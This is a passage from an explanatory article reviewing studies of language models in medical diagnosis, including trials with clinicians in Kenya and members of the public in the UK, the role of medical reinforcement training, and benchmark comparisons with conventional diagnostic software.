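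Six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes and judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Some of that improvement may reflect better record-keeping, since the tool also pointed out gaps in the notes. Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, fell by 23%, but they were so rare that the difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful benefit.

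Members of the public had much more trouble using the models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any other source they liked.

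| Stage | Included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 90.8–99.2% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7–73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

The control group, who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge, identified relevant conditions significantly more often than people using a model. All groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

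The loss between the first two rows came partly from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Training on simulated consultations tries to teach models to ask better questions, which might recover some of those details. The second loss is harder to fix by training the model on diagnosis alone. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and participants were little better at picking out the correct ones.

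Bean and colleagues then compared these results with two tests that didn't need human participants. The models' scores on matching exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Simulated participants did better than real ones, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real participants. This is a warning for groups that train and test medical models on simulated patients, although the simulations in ResidencyRL are newer and more elaborate.

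### How much comes from medical training?

The medical RLVR described earlier may have contributed little to the performance of the models that did well in these studies. OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed how many medical questions with checkable answers they used to train o1 or Gemini. These models also differ from their predecessors in other ways, possibly including size, general training data and fine-tuning, so the improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview on the journal cases can't be attributed to any one change.

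Rao and colleagues compared 11 reasoning models with 10 others. The reasoning models averaged 0.76 on the study's overall score and the others 0.67. That score is the area of a five-sided plot of a model's accuracy at each type of task, as a share of the largest possible area. With accuracies *r*₁ to *r*₅ in order around the plot, it is

$$S = \frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

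A model with the same accuracy *r* on every task scores *r*², which exaggerates the differences between good models. Scores of 0.76 and 0.67 correspond to accuracies of about 87% and 82%, so the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy is closer to 5 points than 9. Some of that advantage probably comes from their being newer on average. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, was in the top group with GPT-5 and Grok 4.

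AMIE is some evidence that specialised medical training isn't essential. Google built it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general reasoning model, with no medical fine-tuning. Gemini's general training may have included medical questions, but the developers adapted it for clinical use by rewriting its instructions with advice from clinicians. Under these instructions, AMIE went through five phases, from greeting the patient to checking that they had understood, and kept a running list of likely diagnoses and missing information.

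The software around a model can therefore matter as well as the model's training. Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator is another such system. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that, in a peer-reviewed study under simulated conditions, it diagnosed more accurately than general doctors and chose cheaper tests.

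There is also a mismatch between the models with the best diagnostic results and the models in the randomised trials.

| Setting | Model | Reasoning model? | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency records, Boston | o1 | Yes | No |
| Clinic patients, Boston | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No |
| Doctors given flawed advice | GPT-4o | No | Yes |
| Clinics in Kenya | GPT-4o | No | Yes |
| Members of the public, UK | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | No | Yes |

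The disappointing results with the public may not apply to current reasoning models, and the good results on emergency records don't show that these models would improve patient care. A convincing study would randomly assign doctors or patients to use the same model with or without medical RLVR. The clinicians' comparison of ResidencyRL with its untrained version is the closest to this, but the patients were simulated and the reward didn't come from an answer key.

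No published study appears to have tested HuatuoGPT-o1, AlphaMed, m1 or Med-RLVR with real patients, or had doctors grade the models' diagnoses from real hospital records. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues still tested HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on exam questions. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues compared their small trained model with oncologists on real cancer records, but a language model graded the results.

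Specialised medical models can also do poorly on real cases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* tested seven models, three of them medical, on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. The best model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, a conventional diagnostic program, did so in 35.5%, even though it was given only the patients' symptoms and not the genetic data it can also use.
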